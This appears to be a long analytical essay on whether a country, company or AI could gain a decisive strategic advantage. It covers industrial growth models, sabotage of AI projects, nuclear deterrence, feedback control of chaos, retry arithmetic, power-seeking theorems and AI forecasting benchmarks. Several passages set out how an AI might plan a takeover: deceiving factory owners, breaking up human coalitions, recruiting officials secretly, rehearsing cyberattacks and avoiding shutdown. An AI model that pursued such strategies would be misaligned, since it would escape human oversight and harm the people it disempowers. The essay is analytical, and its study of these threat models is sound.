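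Robot prices are more encouraging for people who expect rapid growth. Binder reports that by August 2026 Unitree was selling a child-sized humanoid for about $13,500. Binder's *The AI industrial explosion part 1* put the current cost of humanoid robots in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars. Davidson and Hadshar estimated in 2025 that manufacturers had made fewer than 100,000 humanoids in total. The annual doubling in the last row is still a prediction.

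The calculation also assumes that both growth rates stay constant, that the leader keeps control of its own output, and that nobody changes sides. Most importantly, it assumes that the others never learn to grow as fast as the leader. Binder notes that if they also start doubling every year, but two years later, the leader's head start means four times the production. A country that starts with 25 per cent of world output would then raise its share to only about 56 per cent and stay there. To reach 90 per cent, it would need a head start of five years.

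The leader could manage with less if growth accelerated as economies became larger. This is the main argument in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). If AI can do all the work, more output pays for more AI labour, which produces more output. In Forethought's simple model, an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size:

Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t)

Here Y₀ is the starting output and k is a constant. If the leader starts with 60 per cent of total output and its rivals with 40 per cent, the rivals' output grows only 2.7-fold in the time the leader's grows 16-fold. The leader then has 90 per cent. If both had doubled every year, the leader would have stayed at 60 per cent. Forethought acknowledges that most economists do not expect AI to accelerate growth significantly.

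Trade makes the model less favourable to a small leader. Countries that trade freely grow as one economy, so if the countries producing the other 75 per cent of world output formed a bloc, it would outgrow the leader. Forethought concludes that the leader must start with more than half of world output. It finds it plausible that the United States could reach that share, because Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. A share of 25 per cent cannot rise eightfold, but an eightfold rise in the ratio of American output to everyone else's, from 1:3 to 8:3, would bring the American share to 73 per cent. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output.

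### People who can refuse

Factories need land, electricity, permits and imported machinery, and particular people can refuse to provide them. Binder replies that refusals would only move the factories elsewhere. If one US state banned the robots, its neighbours would profit instead, and if the United States banned them, China might not. "Someone would say yes," Binder writes. If each of 50 governments independently had a 90 per cent chance of refusing, the chance that at least one would agree would be 99.5 per cent.

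However, this argument only supports the claim that somebody will have an industrial explosion, and an actor that wants to dominate the world needs to have it first. If a company's own government refuses to let it build factories, it cannot count its rival's factories as a success. An AI needs factories whose owners it controls or can deceive. *When will AI transform the physical world?*, by Davidson and MacAskill, discusses whether an authoritarian state could lose the race to human-level AI but win the industrial one. If it could, a few decisions about permits might determine which country dominates.

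Some suppliers also have no substitute. The Dutch company ASML makes machines that the most advanced chip factories need, and Forethought accepts that a country cut off from them would have to rediscover how to make them. It imagines that a sudden end to trade might cut every country's output to a third, but argues that a leader with more than half of world output would keep its share and soon recover. If output doubled every year, recovery would take about 19 months. Forethought says the sacrifice might last only "a few weeks", but it is describing an economy that already doubles every week or so. Separating gradually from foreign suppliers would reduce output less but give rivals more time to respond.

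Readers of *The AI industrial explosion part 1* raised the same problem. One argued that chip production, which is very complex and slow to expand, might become the bottleneck after a few doublings. Binder answered that chips make up only a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, but had not yet investigated the industry in detail. An input that makes up a small part of total costs can still limit growth if it has no substitute.

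Binder has a better reply about human workers. If robots could do 19 of every 20 tasks, the people freed from those tasks could do the remaining one, and production could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. On the table's assumptions, a leader that started with 25 per cent of world output would have about 85 per cent by then.

### Rivals that copy and combine

Forethought thinks the most serious objection to its argument is that rivals can copy the leader. The leader has to invent new technologies, but its rivals can buy its robots and take them apart, hire its engineers, steal its designs or train their AI on the outputs of the leader's AI. China and Japan grew quickly in the twentieth century partly by adopting existing foreign technologies. More recently, the Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training methods.

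The leader's own companies would help its rivals catch up. Most of the world's workers and factories are outside the United States, so American AI companies would earn more by selling their services abroad than by keeping them at home. Forethought describes American AI instructing German workers in German factories, which would then build robots on German soil. To prevent this, the government would have to block profitable sales by companies that are competing fiercely with one another. Forethought thinks that a small group that had seized power in a coup might do so, although the apparently peaceful economic route would then depend on a coup, or that the United States and its allies might extend their existing controls on chip exports to exclude authoritarian countries.

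Allies might also worry that their coalition would split after it won. If 51 of 100 equal partners can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Anyone who foresees this has a reason not to join. Forethought replies that a shared ideology or a binding commitment might hold the coalition together, and that a single country could forbid its regions to break away.

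A single company could keep its secrets more easily but would start much further behind. Forethought supposes that the company acquires $1 trillion of physical capital and has nine months before a competitor matches its AI. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion. To overtake it in that time, the company would have to double its capital every month, reaching $512 trillion after nine doublings. Forethought originally expected slower growth, though in a later note it calls this speed more plausible if AI software improves rapidly first. The government would also have to refrain from intervening while the company built an industrial base larger than the government's own.

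### Sabotage during the climb

Forethought deliberately leaves military intervention out of its analysis, while Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang make it central to theirs. They argue that no great power will stand by while a rival gains overwhelming superiority through AI or loses control of it. Spies would first find out where the important work was happening. Insiders or hackers might then secretly spoil a training run. If that failed, a government could attack the data centre's cooling or power supply, and finally the building itself. Hendrycks and colleagues call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction.

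Defending against all this would be slow and expensive. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that an underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and could bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Rivals could sabotage it during construction, and it would be very hard to enlarge afterwards.

Multiple rivals make the problem worse. Binder's robot builders need only one government to agree, but a would-be dominator needs every capable rival to hold back. If three rivals each independently had a 30 per cent chance of attacking, the chance of at least one attack would be about 66 per cent. These decisions are particulars, and growth in the leader's output does not make them predictable.

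The historical evidence for preventive attacks is mixed. Hendrycks and colleagues mention the Stuxnet computer worm, which aimed to sabotage Iran's nuclear enrichment, and note that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but never did. Pimpale notes that senior American officers advocated a preventive war against the Soviet Union before it could build up its nuclear forces, but President Eisenhower rejected the idea because of the expected deaths. A cyberattack would be much easier to order than a nuclear war, so these cases may understate the danger to a data centre.

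Defenders of the growth route can reply that sabotage usually only delays the leader, and a year's delay does not help much if the rival cannot use it to catch up. Sabotage also becomes harder as the economy grows. A few large data centres are easy to find, but thousands of robot factories are much harder to disable without starting an open war. Rivals may also never see an obvious moment to attack, since a country can outgrow the others without threatening anyone or breaking any international rule. The leader is therefore most vulnerable early on, when it depends on a few sites and has not yet gained much from its growth.

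### Nuclear retaliation

A state whose economy was nine times as large as all the others combined could still lose its cities to a small number of missiles. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore distinguish "subnuclear dominance", which would let a state subdue its adversaries in other ways but leave their nuclear deterrents intact, from a "strategic monopoly", which would overturn the nuclear balance. Only a strategic monopoly would give the state complete control over its rivals.

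To prevent retaliation, the leader might find every submarine and mobile launcher, or build defences that stopped whatever the victim fired back. Either would have to be almost perfect. If 200 warheads survived a first strike and the defences had a 99 per cent chance of stopping each one, two would get through on average. For a 90 per cent chance of stopping all 200, the defences would need about a 99.95 per cent chance of stopping each one.

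A large economy can buy some of this reliability. If each interceptor has an 80 per cent chance of hitting, and the defender fires five at every warhead, the chance that all five miss is 0.2⁵, or about one in 3,000. A thousand interceptors would have about a 94 per cent chance of stopping all of 200 warheads. An economy that doubles every year could easily produce that many. But this calculation holds only if the misses are independent. A decoy that fools one interceptor may fool the other four, so firing more of the same kind would not help. The leader would also have to trust a system that it had never been able to test against a real attack.

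Some defenders of the growth route might argue that the leader could simply become richer, without attacking its rivals. The rivals could threaten nuclear war over an invasion, but the same threat would be hard to believe over rising exports. Forethought points out that less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that claimed most of the solar system's resources could make a temporary lead permanent. If each country claimed resources in proportion to its output, the leader's share would not rise, but its rivals could no longer catch up by copying its technology.

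That would be extraordinary power, but the leader's rivals could still govern themselves and develop weapons while their deterrents protected them. The leader would have a decisive strategic advantage only if it could eventually stop them. The record of stronger states in war is part of the evidence on whether greater resources would let it do so by force. An AI or a small group in charge would also need forces that obeyed it.

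### How long a lead must last

A leader that starts with 25 per cent of world output needs to stay ahead for about five doublings of its output to reach 90 per cent, if its rivals barely grow. Starting from 50 per cent, it needs a little over three. The best test is therefore to compare how long rivals take to copy the leader with how long its economy takes to double. A one-year lag would be far too short if output doubled annually but more than long enough if it doubled monthly.

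The evidence on how quickly rivals can copy a leader is mixed. DeepSeek released R1 about four months after OpenAI announced o1, the first prominent reasoning model. But Japan and China took decades to catch up in manufacturing, even though they could buy foreign machines and study foreign methods. If automated industry spreads as slowly as earlier industry did, a leader could have plenty of time. If AI can teach any competent factory to build robots, the lag might be closer to DeepSeek's.

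The first largely automated factories would provide much better evidence by showing how quickly they could reproduce all their own equipment, including the chips, and how soon factories in other countries matched them. A doubling time that fell from six years to one while foreign copies remained several years behind would strongly support the growth route. It would also be strong support if a government kept blocking profitable exports despite pressure from its own companies, or if a major AI project recovered from sabotage within weeks. None of this would settle the nuclear question. The most important evidence on that would be a reliable way to track submarines, which a government would probably keep secret.

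## The view that good plans need little prediction

A commenter on Heninger and Johnson's post about the limits of superintelligence accepted their physics but denied that it mattered much. The commenter argued that someone with a capable and obedient AI would ask it for plans, not for predictions of unpredictable things, and that it would produce plans that "do not rely on predicting unpredictable things". Such a plan is a prediction-light strategy, meaning it succeeds in most plausible futures without a forecast of which one will occur.

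Engineers already choose designs that need little prediction. A reader of Van Nostrand and Altair's post on the practical uses of chaos theory gave an example. The reader had written a program that evolved designs for trebuchets, medieval machines that throw stones with a swinging arm. Its final design was very efficient, but it depended on precise timing after several swings of a double pendulum, which is chaotic, so the reader concluded that nobody could build it. An AI planning a takeover could likewise discard fragile plans before trying them, but it would still have to find a sturdy plan, and there may not be one.

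### Expecting a win without foreseeing the moves

An outsider can sometimes predict that a plan will work without knowing what the plan is. In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky imagined watching the chess champion Garry Kasparov play a weaker grandmaster. Yudkowsky did not play well enough to guess Kasparov's moves but could still predict that Kasparov would win. He also imagined a friend driving a visitor to the airport through a city the visitor doesn't know. The visitor cannot predict a single turn but expects to arrive, because the friend wants to get there, drives well and knows the way.

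A reader in the LessWrong discussion of *Belief in Intelligence* compared Kasparov with a pinball machine. Anyone who knows the odds of each bounce can work out that the ball will reach the bottom, but the reader argued that predicting Kasparov's win requires knowing that he is trying to win, not just the odds of each of his choices. In principle, a complete table of both players' odds in every possible position would also be enough to predict the win. But nobody could write that table down, and knowing the goal makes the prediction far easier.

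Both of Yudkowsky's examples concern what a spectator can predict. The person acting needs more foresight. Kasparov calculates several moves ahead, and the driver knows where the roads lead.

The spectator who predicts the winner also takes the player's strength for granted. Chess players earn their ratings over many games, and under the standard formula a player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76 per cent. There is no comparable record for estimating an AI's ability to overthrow a government. Anyone who argues that a superintelligence would win because it is the stronger player is therefore assuming that greater intelligence makes a player much better at overthrowing governments, which Barak and Edelman dispute.

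### Steering a chaotic system

Feedback control replaces one long forecast with many short ones. The controller measures the system, compares it with the target, corrects it and measures again. Ott, Grebogi and Yorke showed in *Controlling Chaos* (1990) that very small corrections can be enough even when the system is chaotic.

A chaotic system typically passes close to an infinite number of regular patterns, but it cannot stay in any of them because the slightest error pushes it away. In the method of Ott and colleagues, the controller chooses a useful pattern, waits until the system comes near it, and then makes small changes to an adjustable setting to keep it there. They point out that chaos can be a great advantage, because the same small changes can hold a chaotic system in any of many different patterns but would hardly affect a system already following a stable one. The controller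 can learn how the system responds from a record of measurements, so it does not need to know the system's equations. By August 1990, other researchers had used the method on a physical system and could switch it between two patterns at will.

The logistic map shows how little the controller has to predict. Each value of x, between 0 and 1, determines the next:

x → rx(1 − x)

When the setting r is 3.9, the sequence is chaotic, but one value of x repeats forever. This fixed point satisfies x = 3.9x(1 − x), so it is 2.9/3.9, or about 0.744. Near it, each step multiplies a small error in x by about 2 − r, which is −1.9, so the error switches sides and almost doubles. An error of 0.001 grows to about 0.1 in seven steps, and soon afterwards x could be almost anywhere in its range.

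The controller can cancel the error by adjusting r. Near the fixed point, a small increase in r raises the next value of x by about 0.19 times the increase (0.744 × 0.256). That rise has to offset 1.9 times the current error, so the controller must change r by about ten times the error. If x is 0.001 too high, the controller raises r from 3.9 to 3.91 for one step, and x lands within about 0.00001 of the fixed point.

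Controlling x is feasible even when forecasting it far ahead is not. If errors grow 1.9-fold at each step, predicting x to within 0.1 a hundred steps ahead requires knowing its starting value to about 29 decimal places. A controller that measures x to within 0.001 at every step can hold it within about 0.002 of the target indefinitely. It still has to predict how x will respond to a change in r, but only one step ahead.

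### What the controller needs

A controller needs information. In *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, Touchette and Lloyd proved that each bit of information a controller gathers (the answer to one evenly balanced yes-or-no question) lets it remove at most one extra bit of uncertainty about the system. They also simulated the logistic map with r at about 3.78, where their controller held x near the fixed point for 100 steps, but the instability returned as soon as they switched the controller off.

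A controller limited to small corrections also has to wait. If it can change r by no more than 0.05, it can catch x only when x is within about 0.005 of the fixed point. Since x wanders between roughly 0.1 and 0.98, it might take on the order of a hundred steps to come that close. *Persistence of Li-Yorke chaos in systems with relay* (2017), which applies the method at this same fixed point, notes that the wait gets longer as the permitted changes get smaller. A random disturbance can also knock the system out of the controller's reach, which restarts the wait. Ott and colleagues accept that their method is ineffective if this happens often.

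The method may be hardest to apply to politics, because nobody has thousands of records of the same political crisis returning to nearly the same state. In *Guiding Chaotic Orbits*, Otani and Jones (1997) describe a learning phase in which the controller searches past measurements for times when the system nearly repeated itself. In a simple chaotic model, they found 182 repeating patterns in one set of 10,000 data points but only 56 in a set of 2,500.

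Otani and Jones also describe a cruder approach, changing a setting so much that the chaos disappears. If r is 2.8, errors shrink by a fifth at each step, and x settles at about 0.643 without further corrections. A powerful actor may often prefer this approach. A company that buys its only supplier, for example, no longer has to anticipate the supplier's decisions. But buying the supplier takes a lot of money, whereas controlling chaos was appealing because tiny corrections would be enough.

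### Experiments with simulated weather

In *Control simulation experiment with Lorenz's butterfly attractor*, Miyoshi and Sun (2022) extended feedback control to a more complicated simulation, Lorenz's three-variable model of convection. The model's state circles within one of two "wings" and switches between them at irregular times, and they tried to keep it in one wing. About nine times per circuit, their controller took imperfect measurements and ran three forecasts that looked four circuits ahead. If any forecast switched wings, the controller compared it with one that did not and nudged the system towards the latter. Nudges smaller than 3 per cent of the measurement error were enough. Random nudges were ineffective, so the controller needed its forecasts to choose which way to push.

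Sawada, Minamide and colleagues (2025), in *Data-driven Exploration of Tropical Cyclone's Controllability*, tried to weaken a cyclone in a realistic weather model. Every hour for three days, their controller made a one-hour forecast and removed water vapour from the air near the sea surface, mostly about 250 kilometres from the storm's centre. This weakened the storm in five of the six versions of the experiment, but not in the one that intervened in the fewest places. Sawada and colleagues suggest that each intervention could cover less than 1,000 square kilometres, whereas an earlier study had concluded that weakening a storm by cooling the ocean would require cooling around 100,000 square kilometres.

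The corrections covered a small area but were strong. Sawada and colleagues estimate that they were equivalent to cutting evaporation from the sea surface by 25 to 50 per cent. The researchers do not propose doing this to a real storm. Their controller also had an unrealistic advantage, because its forecasts came from the same model that generated the cyclone. Project STORMFURY seeded real hurricanes between 1962 and 1981, but researchers never established a reliable effect on their intensity.

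### Opponents who correct too

Unlike a cyclone, human opponents would try to undo the corrections. In the discussion of Heninger and Johnson's post, one commenter argued that chaotic systems are unusually easy to steer because tiny influences have large effects. Others replied that the influence disappears once the actor loses access to the system, and that opponents who observe and correct more often can cancel the efforts of a much more intelligent actor. Opponents might also make some decisions at random so that the actor can't anticipate them.

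The logistic map gives a rough idea of how much opposition a controller can withstand. Suppose an opponent can also change r at each step, by at most b, and always pushes x in the worst direction. One push moves x by up to 0.19b. This error would grow 1.9-fold by the next step, so to cancel it the controller must be able to change r by at least 1.9b, almost twice as much as the opponent can. If the controller can't, the error grows at every step until x escapes.

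The result depends on the fixed point being unstable. If errors shrank on their own, the controller could manage with less influence than its opponent. A plotter who must hold together a coalition of quarrelling generals may be in the weaker position, since one hostile general could break it up. But the same asymmetry would help an AI whose immediate aim was to disrupt a human coalition.

### Choosing a plan without probabilities

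An actor that cannot keep correcting its plan can still choose one that does not depend on a single forecast. Telephone companies learned this when they tried to eliminate errors with ever more powerful lines. According to Van Nostrand and Altair, work by the mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot showed that some errors were inevitable, so the companies needed redundancy to compensate for them.

Robert Lempert and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed a more systematic approach called robust decision making. Planners usually start with a forecast and choose the plan that suits it best. In robust decision making, analysts start with a plan, simulate it in hundreds or thousands of possible futures, identify the conditions in which it fails, and then revise it. Water agencies in the western United States have used the method to plan for an uncertain climate.

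One way to compare the plans is by their regret, which is the difference between what a plan achieves in a given future and what the best available plan would have achieved in that future. The minimax-regret rule is to choose the plan whose largest possible regret is smallest. Suppose a company wants to have as much computing power as possible five years from now but does not know how governments will behave. The invented figures below show the computing power each plan would produce, with the regret in brackets.

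| Plan | Host government stays friendly | Host government seizes a site | Chip exports stop | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One very large site | 100 (0) | 0 (60) | 60 (0) | 60 |
| Smaller sites in several countries | 80 (20) | 60 (0) | 40 (20) | 20 |
| Rented computers | 50 (50) | 50 (10) | 10 (50) | 50 |

The rule favours the smaller sites, which are never more than 20 units worse than the best choice. The company can apply the rule without knowing the probability of any of the three futures. Those probabilities would still be useful, because the single large site has the higher expected output if the chance of a seizure is below 25 per cent. A good forecast of one government's decision could therefore change the plan, but the company can do reasonably well without it.

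However, the table protects the company only against futures that somebody thought to include. If all the governments agreed to seize the company's sites and ban it from renting computers, every plan would produce nothing.

The rule is also less suitable for a race, because an actor that wants to dominate the world has to beat even its luckiest rival. The company gives up 20 units whenever the host government would have stayed friendly. Suppose ten rivals each gamble on one large site, and each independently has an even chance of a friendly host. The chance that at least one of them ends up with 100 units, ahead of the cautious company's 80, is 99.9 per cent.

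### Gathering money, computers and options

Some preparations are useful in almost any future. An actor with plenty of money does not have to know in advance whether it will need to spend it on lawyers, factories or bribes. In 2012 Bostrom generalised this idea into the instrumental convergence thesis. It holds that certain intermediate goals, such as acquiring resources, would help an agent achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Survival is another such goal, since "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead", as the computer scientist Stuart Russell put it in a line quoted in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022).

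Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a mathematical version in 2021. They considered an agent that moves among a finite number of states and receives a reward in each. They defined the power of a state, roughly, as the value of the best future the agent could reach from it, averaged over many possible sets of rewards. Suppose that shutting down leads to one permanent state, while staying on lets the agent choose among nine others. If the rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, the reward for shutting down averages 0.5, while the best of the other nine averages 0.9. Shutting down is the best choice in only a tenth of the possible ways to arrange the rewards among the ten states.

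Turner and colleagues extend this reasoning to more complicated environments. They prove that, for most arrangements of rewards, states with more options have more power and the best policy keeps options open. "Most" here counts possible arrangements of rewards, not AI systems that anyone is likely to build. The theorems also assume an agent that maximises a sum of rewards over time and always chooses the best policy.

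Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that these results do not show that AI would try to disempower humanity. The theorems are mainly about avoiding shutdown, and an agent could avoid shutdown without taking over the world. Thorstad also shows that the result is easy to change. If we replace the single shutdown state with 20 harmless dream states, in which the agent does things like counting sheep, a dream is the best state in 20 out of every 29 arrangements, so most agents should go to sleep and stay there. Either they would do so, and the danger is easy to remove, or they would see that the dreams are much alike, and counting states is a poor guide to what they will do.

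Thorstad's final objection is that we learn little about how an agent will behave with its actual rewards by shuffling them. Thorstad also separates Bostrom's claim that some things are useful for many goals from the claim that agents are likely to pursue them. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but it doesn't follow that Thorstad would rob a bank to get it, since Thorstad also cares about other people and the rule of law.

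These are serious objections to the claim that AI systems will seek power by default, but they matter much less for an actor that already wants to dominate the world. The argument about such an actor relies only on the first half of the thesis, that resources are useful for many purposes, which Thorstad does not dispute.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends a more general version of this first half. A rational agent can never do worse by choosing a position that lets it bring about everything another position does and more. Survival and free information meet this condition with a little idealisation, and general-purpose resources such as money and computing power roughly do. But most real choices give up some possibilities to gain others, and Tarsney proves that no ranking by power can settle all of them.

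Tarsney's proof uses a choice between two kinds of influence over, for example, ten possible outcomes. The first option lets the agent rule out any one outcome and makes the other nine equally likely. The second lets the agent raise the chance of any one outcome to 25 per cent and leaves each of the others at about 8 per cent. An agent that cares only about avoiding one outcome should take the first option, which guarantees success. An agent that cares only about achieving one outcome should take the second, which gives it a 25 per cent chance of success instead of 11.

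An actor that will settle only for world domination resembles the agent with only one acceptable outcome. Insurance against particular disasters is worth less to it than to an actor with modest aims, and it may have to take risks that a cautious planner would avoid. Tarsney argues that most rational agents would find nearly absolute power tempting if they had a good chance of getting it, and might make large sacrifices or take large risks to get it. In a world of many strong competitors, seeking power is usually dangerous and closes off other options.

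So gathering resources is a good strategy for much of the way to a decisive strategic advantage, and it needs little prediction, but at some point the actor has to use those resources against people who can resist. Extra money and computers give it more ways to do this and more chances to try.

### The arithmetic of retries

A plan with many steps can easily fail if every step has to work the first time. Suppose a plan has ten steps, each with a 90 per cent chance of success. The chance that all ten succeed is 0.9¹⁰, or 35 per cent. If the actor can repeat each step once, a step fails only when both attempts fail, so its chance of success rises to 99 per cent. The chance that the whole plan succeeds is then 0.99¹⁰, or 90 per cent. The actor does not need to predict which steps will fail, but it must notice when one has failed.

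Repeated attempts can also make an unlikely success likely. If each attempt has a 10 per cent chance of working, the chance of at least one success in n independent attempts is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which reaches 90 per cent at 22 attempts. An AI looking for an investor could easily send 22 proposals, and the refusals would do it little harm.

Failures are more costly when they alert opponents. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability p and each failure has a probability d of ending the whole campaign. An actor that keeps trying until it succeeds or someone stops it has a chance of success of

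p/[p + (1 − p)d]

If p is 10 per cent and d is 20 per cent, this is 0.1/0.28, or about 36 per cent. The next table shows how quickly the benefit of retrying disappears as failure becomes more dangerous.

| Chance that a failure ends the campaign | Chance of ever succeeding, at 10% per attempt |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 1% | 92% |
| 5% | 69% |
| 20% | 36% |
| 50% | 18% |
| 100% | 10% |

To have a 90 per cent chance of success, the actor must either reduce the danger of each failure to about 1.2 per cent or, if the danger stays at 20 per cent, raise each attempt's chance of success to about 64 per cent. Prediction becomes more valuable again in the second case, since one way to improve an attempt is to predict how people will react to it.

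The ten-step plan is also less likely to succeed if every failure has a 20 per cent chance of ending the campaign. Allowing one repeat of each step then gives a 75 per cent chance of completing the plan, instead of 90 per cent. Allowing unlimited repeats raises this only to 80 per cent.

These calculations hold only if attempts are independent. Suppose "10 per cent" means there is a one-in-ten chance that the method works at all. If it doesn't, the twenty-second attempt will fail for the same reason as the first. The overall chance of success therefore stays at 10 per cent, however many attempts are made. An actor can reduce this problem by trying different methods, but each may require its own preparations.

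Both sides also learn from failure. Suppose that the actor's chance of success starts at 10 per cent and rises by ten percentage points after each failed attempt, while each failure still has a 20 per cent chance of ending the campaign. Its overall chance of success is then about 59 per cent, compared with 36 per cent if its chance on each attempt stayed at 10 per cent. If its opponents learn faster and its chance instead halves after each failure, the overall figure is about 16 per cent. In most conflicts nobody knows beforehand which side will learn faster.

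### Steps that allow no second attempt

For a one-shot step, the overall chance of success is the chance that the first attempt works. A coup is usually a one-shot step, because plotters who fail tend to end up dead, in prison or in exile. A first strike against a nuclear power is an even clearer case, because any of the target's missiles that survive could destroy the attacker before it could try again.

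An actor can sometimes get round this by making many attempts at once. If it makes 22 independent attempts simultaneously, each with a 10 per cent chance of success, it has the same 90 per cent chance of at least one success, and its opponents have no time to learn from the failures. A hacker who needs access to any one of 22 companies might use this method. But having to make more attempts hurts an actor that needs all of them to succeed. If an attacker must disable 22 missile sites and has a 99 per cent chance with each, its chance of disabling all of them is only 80 per cent.

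An AI could also rehearse a cyberattack thousands of times on a copy of the target's software, and the last rehearsal might be very similar to the real attack. Rehearsing a conversation with a general would be less reliable, because the AI cannot copy his circumstances and relationships as exactly.

Once the dominator is in power, the odds shift against it because its opponents can now retry. If 100 independent conspiracies each have a 1 per cent chance of overthrowing it, its chance of surviving them all is 37 per cent. It can improve these odds by arresting conspirators early and preventing those who fail from trying again.

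Raising money, writing software, building factories and making small bets in a market mostly allow repeated failure, so an actor could do them with short-term forecasts and frequent corrections. This approach is least useful for steps that use up the actor's means of trying again, and for steps whose failure reveals its intentions, such as secretly recruiting officials. An actor that cannot avoid such steps needs a high chance of success on the first attempt, so it must either predict particular people's behaviour unusually well or have so much power that their behaviour makes no difference.

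## How far ahead particular events can be forecast

Coup plotters who could predict which generals would join them would have much less need for second attempts. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not give plotters this ability, because trained people already forecast political events about as well as is possible. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, even a superintelligence would have to guess at many steps that can be tried only once.

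### Scoring a forecast

Researchers usually measure accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80 per cent chance that a president will sign a treaty by December. If the president signs, the forecast scores (1 − 0.8)², or 0.04. If not, it scores 0.8², or 0.64. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) gives 0.25 as the score of an unskilled forecaster who always answers 50 per cent.

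That is often too easy a standard. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) explains that a forecaster who gives the same probability every time can do well if most questions have the same answer. In a tournament that the forecasting site Metaculus ran in spring 2026, the answer to 67 per cent of the yes-or-no questions was no. Someone who answered 33 per cent every time, without reading the questions, would have scored 0.22.

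A perfect score of zero is usually impossible. Suppose that, given everything anyone could find out beforehand, an event has probability q, and the forecaster says p. The expected score is

q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

Skill can remove the second term but not the first, which is Narayanan and Kapoor's irreducible error. If the president has an 80 per cent chance of signing, the best possible forecaster will average 0.16, and one who says 60 per cent will average 0.20. Nobody can observe the true probability, q, so we cannot tell whether a forecaster who averages 0.08 is making no avoidable mistakes or is missing evidence that would have settled every question.

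### How skill fades

*AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026) describes how the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed in the 1980s that respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the cold war was going. He collected predictions from 284 experts over about two decades and found that simple statistical rules beat them. The experts' accuracy fell towards chance for events about five years ahead. In later tournaments, which an American intelligence research agency funded from 2011, some volunteers, whom Tetlock called superforecasters, did much better than others and mostly kept their advantage from year to year.

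Forecasting skill fades with distance faster on some questions than on others. *Long range subjective probability* (2016) calls it far-fetched that anyone could name the American president 25 years ahead, but less far-fetched that someone could predict slow-changing things such as borders or the spread of nuclear weapons. Tetlock and colleagues published a test of this idea in 2023, using forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 for up to 25 years ahead. Specialists beat other experts at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would change. A plotter could not have used even the successful forecasts to predict what a particular leader would decide in a particular week.

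There is little other good evidence about horizons longer than a few years. Many old predictions are too vague to score. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* quotes one from 1983 that large farms with absentee owners would not account for "a significant number" of farms. A better test began in 2022, when the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters and subject experts about risks to humanity. The two groups were about equally accurate on the 38 questions with answers by mid-2025, according to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Both may have been close to the best accuracy possible, or expert knowledge may not help much with such questions.

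### AI against the best people

Testing an AI on past events is easy, but the AI may have read the answers during training or may find them in a search. Telling it to pretend not to know them does not reliably solve the problem, according to research that *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) reviews. The most trustworthy tests therefore use questions about events that have not happened yet.

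Metaculus does this and also hides its professional forecasters' answers from the competing bots. It scores the bot team on each yes-or-no question by dividing the probability the team gave to the actual outcome by the probability the professionals gave it, then multiplying the natural logarithm of this ratio by 100. The team averaged −20 in the second quarter of 2025, meaning it typically gave the actual outcome about 18 per cent less probability than the professionals did. It averaged −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 in the summer (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). The summer difference is far too small to distinguish from luck. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot that summer, down from nine in the spring.

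The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench has larger samples but a weaker comparison with people. Half of its questions come from data series such as share prices and counts of armed conflicts. The other half come from forecasting sites, including prediction markets, where the price of a contract that pays out if an event occurs serves as a probability. The institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reports that in October 2025 the best model scored 0.101 and superforecasters 0.081. Its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July 2026 several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, and one, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above them on market questions.

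However, the superforecasters made their predictions in July 2024, on different questions. The institute adjusts for the difficulty of the questions but acknowledges that the comparison gets less reliable over time, and it planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the AI systems are racing against people who "left the track two years ago". The objection is sound, although Good Judgment has a commercial interest in making it because it sells human forecasts.

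The pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found a more serious problem with the market questions. ForecastBench shows every forecaster the market price from ten days before the forecast is due, so a forecaster can do well by copying it. The table gives August 2026 scores on the benchmark's scale, where 100 is perfect.

| Forecaster | Score on market questions |
|---|---|
| Always answers 50 per cent | 50 |
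| ForecastBench's own AI models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Copies the price | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters (2024) | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI | 76.6 |

Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market price they had seen. After correcting for the number of tests, Dominus could not show that any had done better, though Cassi and the superforecasters came closest. ForecastBench's own models lack the search tools that the best systems use, so 51.5 probably understates what AI can do without a price. Still, much of the apparent skill at forecasting single events came from human traders. There is no public market on whether a certain colonel will join a secret plot, so an AI advising the plotters would have to forecast that without a market price.

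### Trends and political decisions

The institute thinks AI has an advantage on data questions because looking up numbers and working out base rates helps in answering them. AI systems matched superforecasters on these questions in May 2026, before any had done so on market questions. Metaculus's spring tournament showed a similar pattern. Bots scored 3.47 points better than the professionals on questions with numerical answers, such as the average price of petrol, but 2.51 points worse on yes-or-no questions, such as whether the American government would designate Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. The comparison included only 21 numerical questions, and Metaculus warns against giving it much weight.

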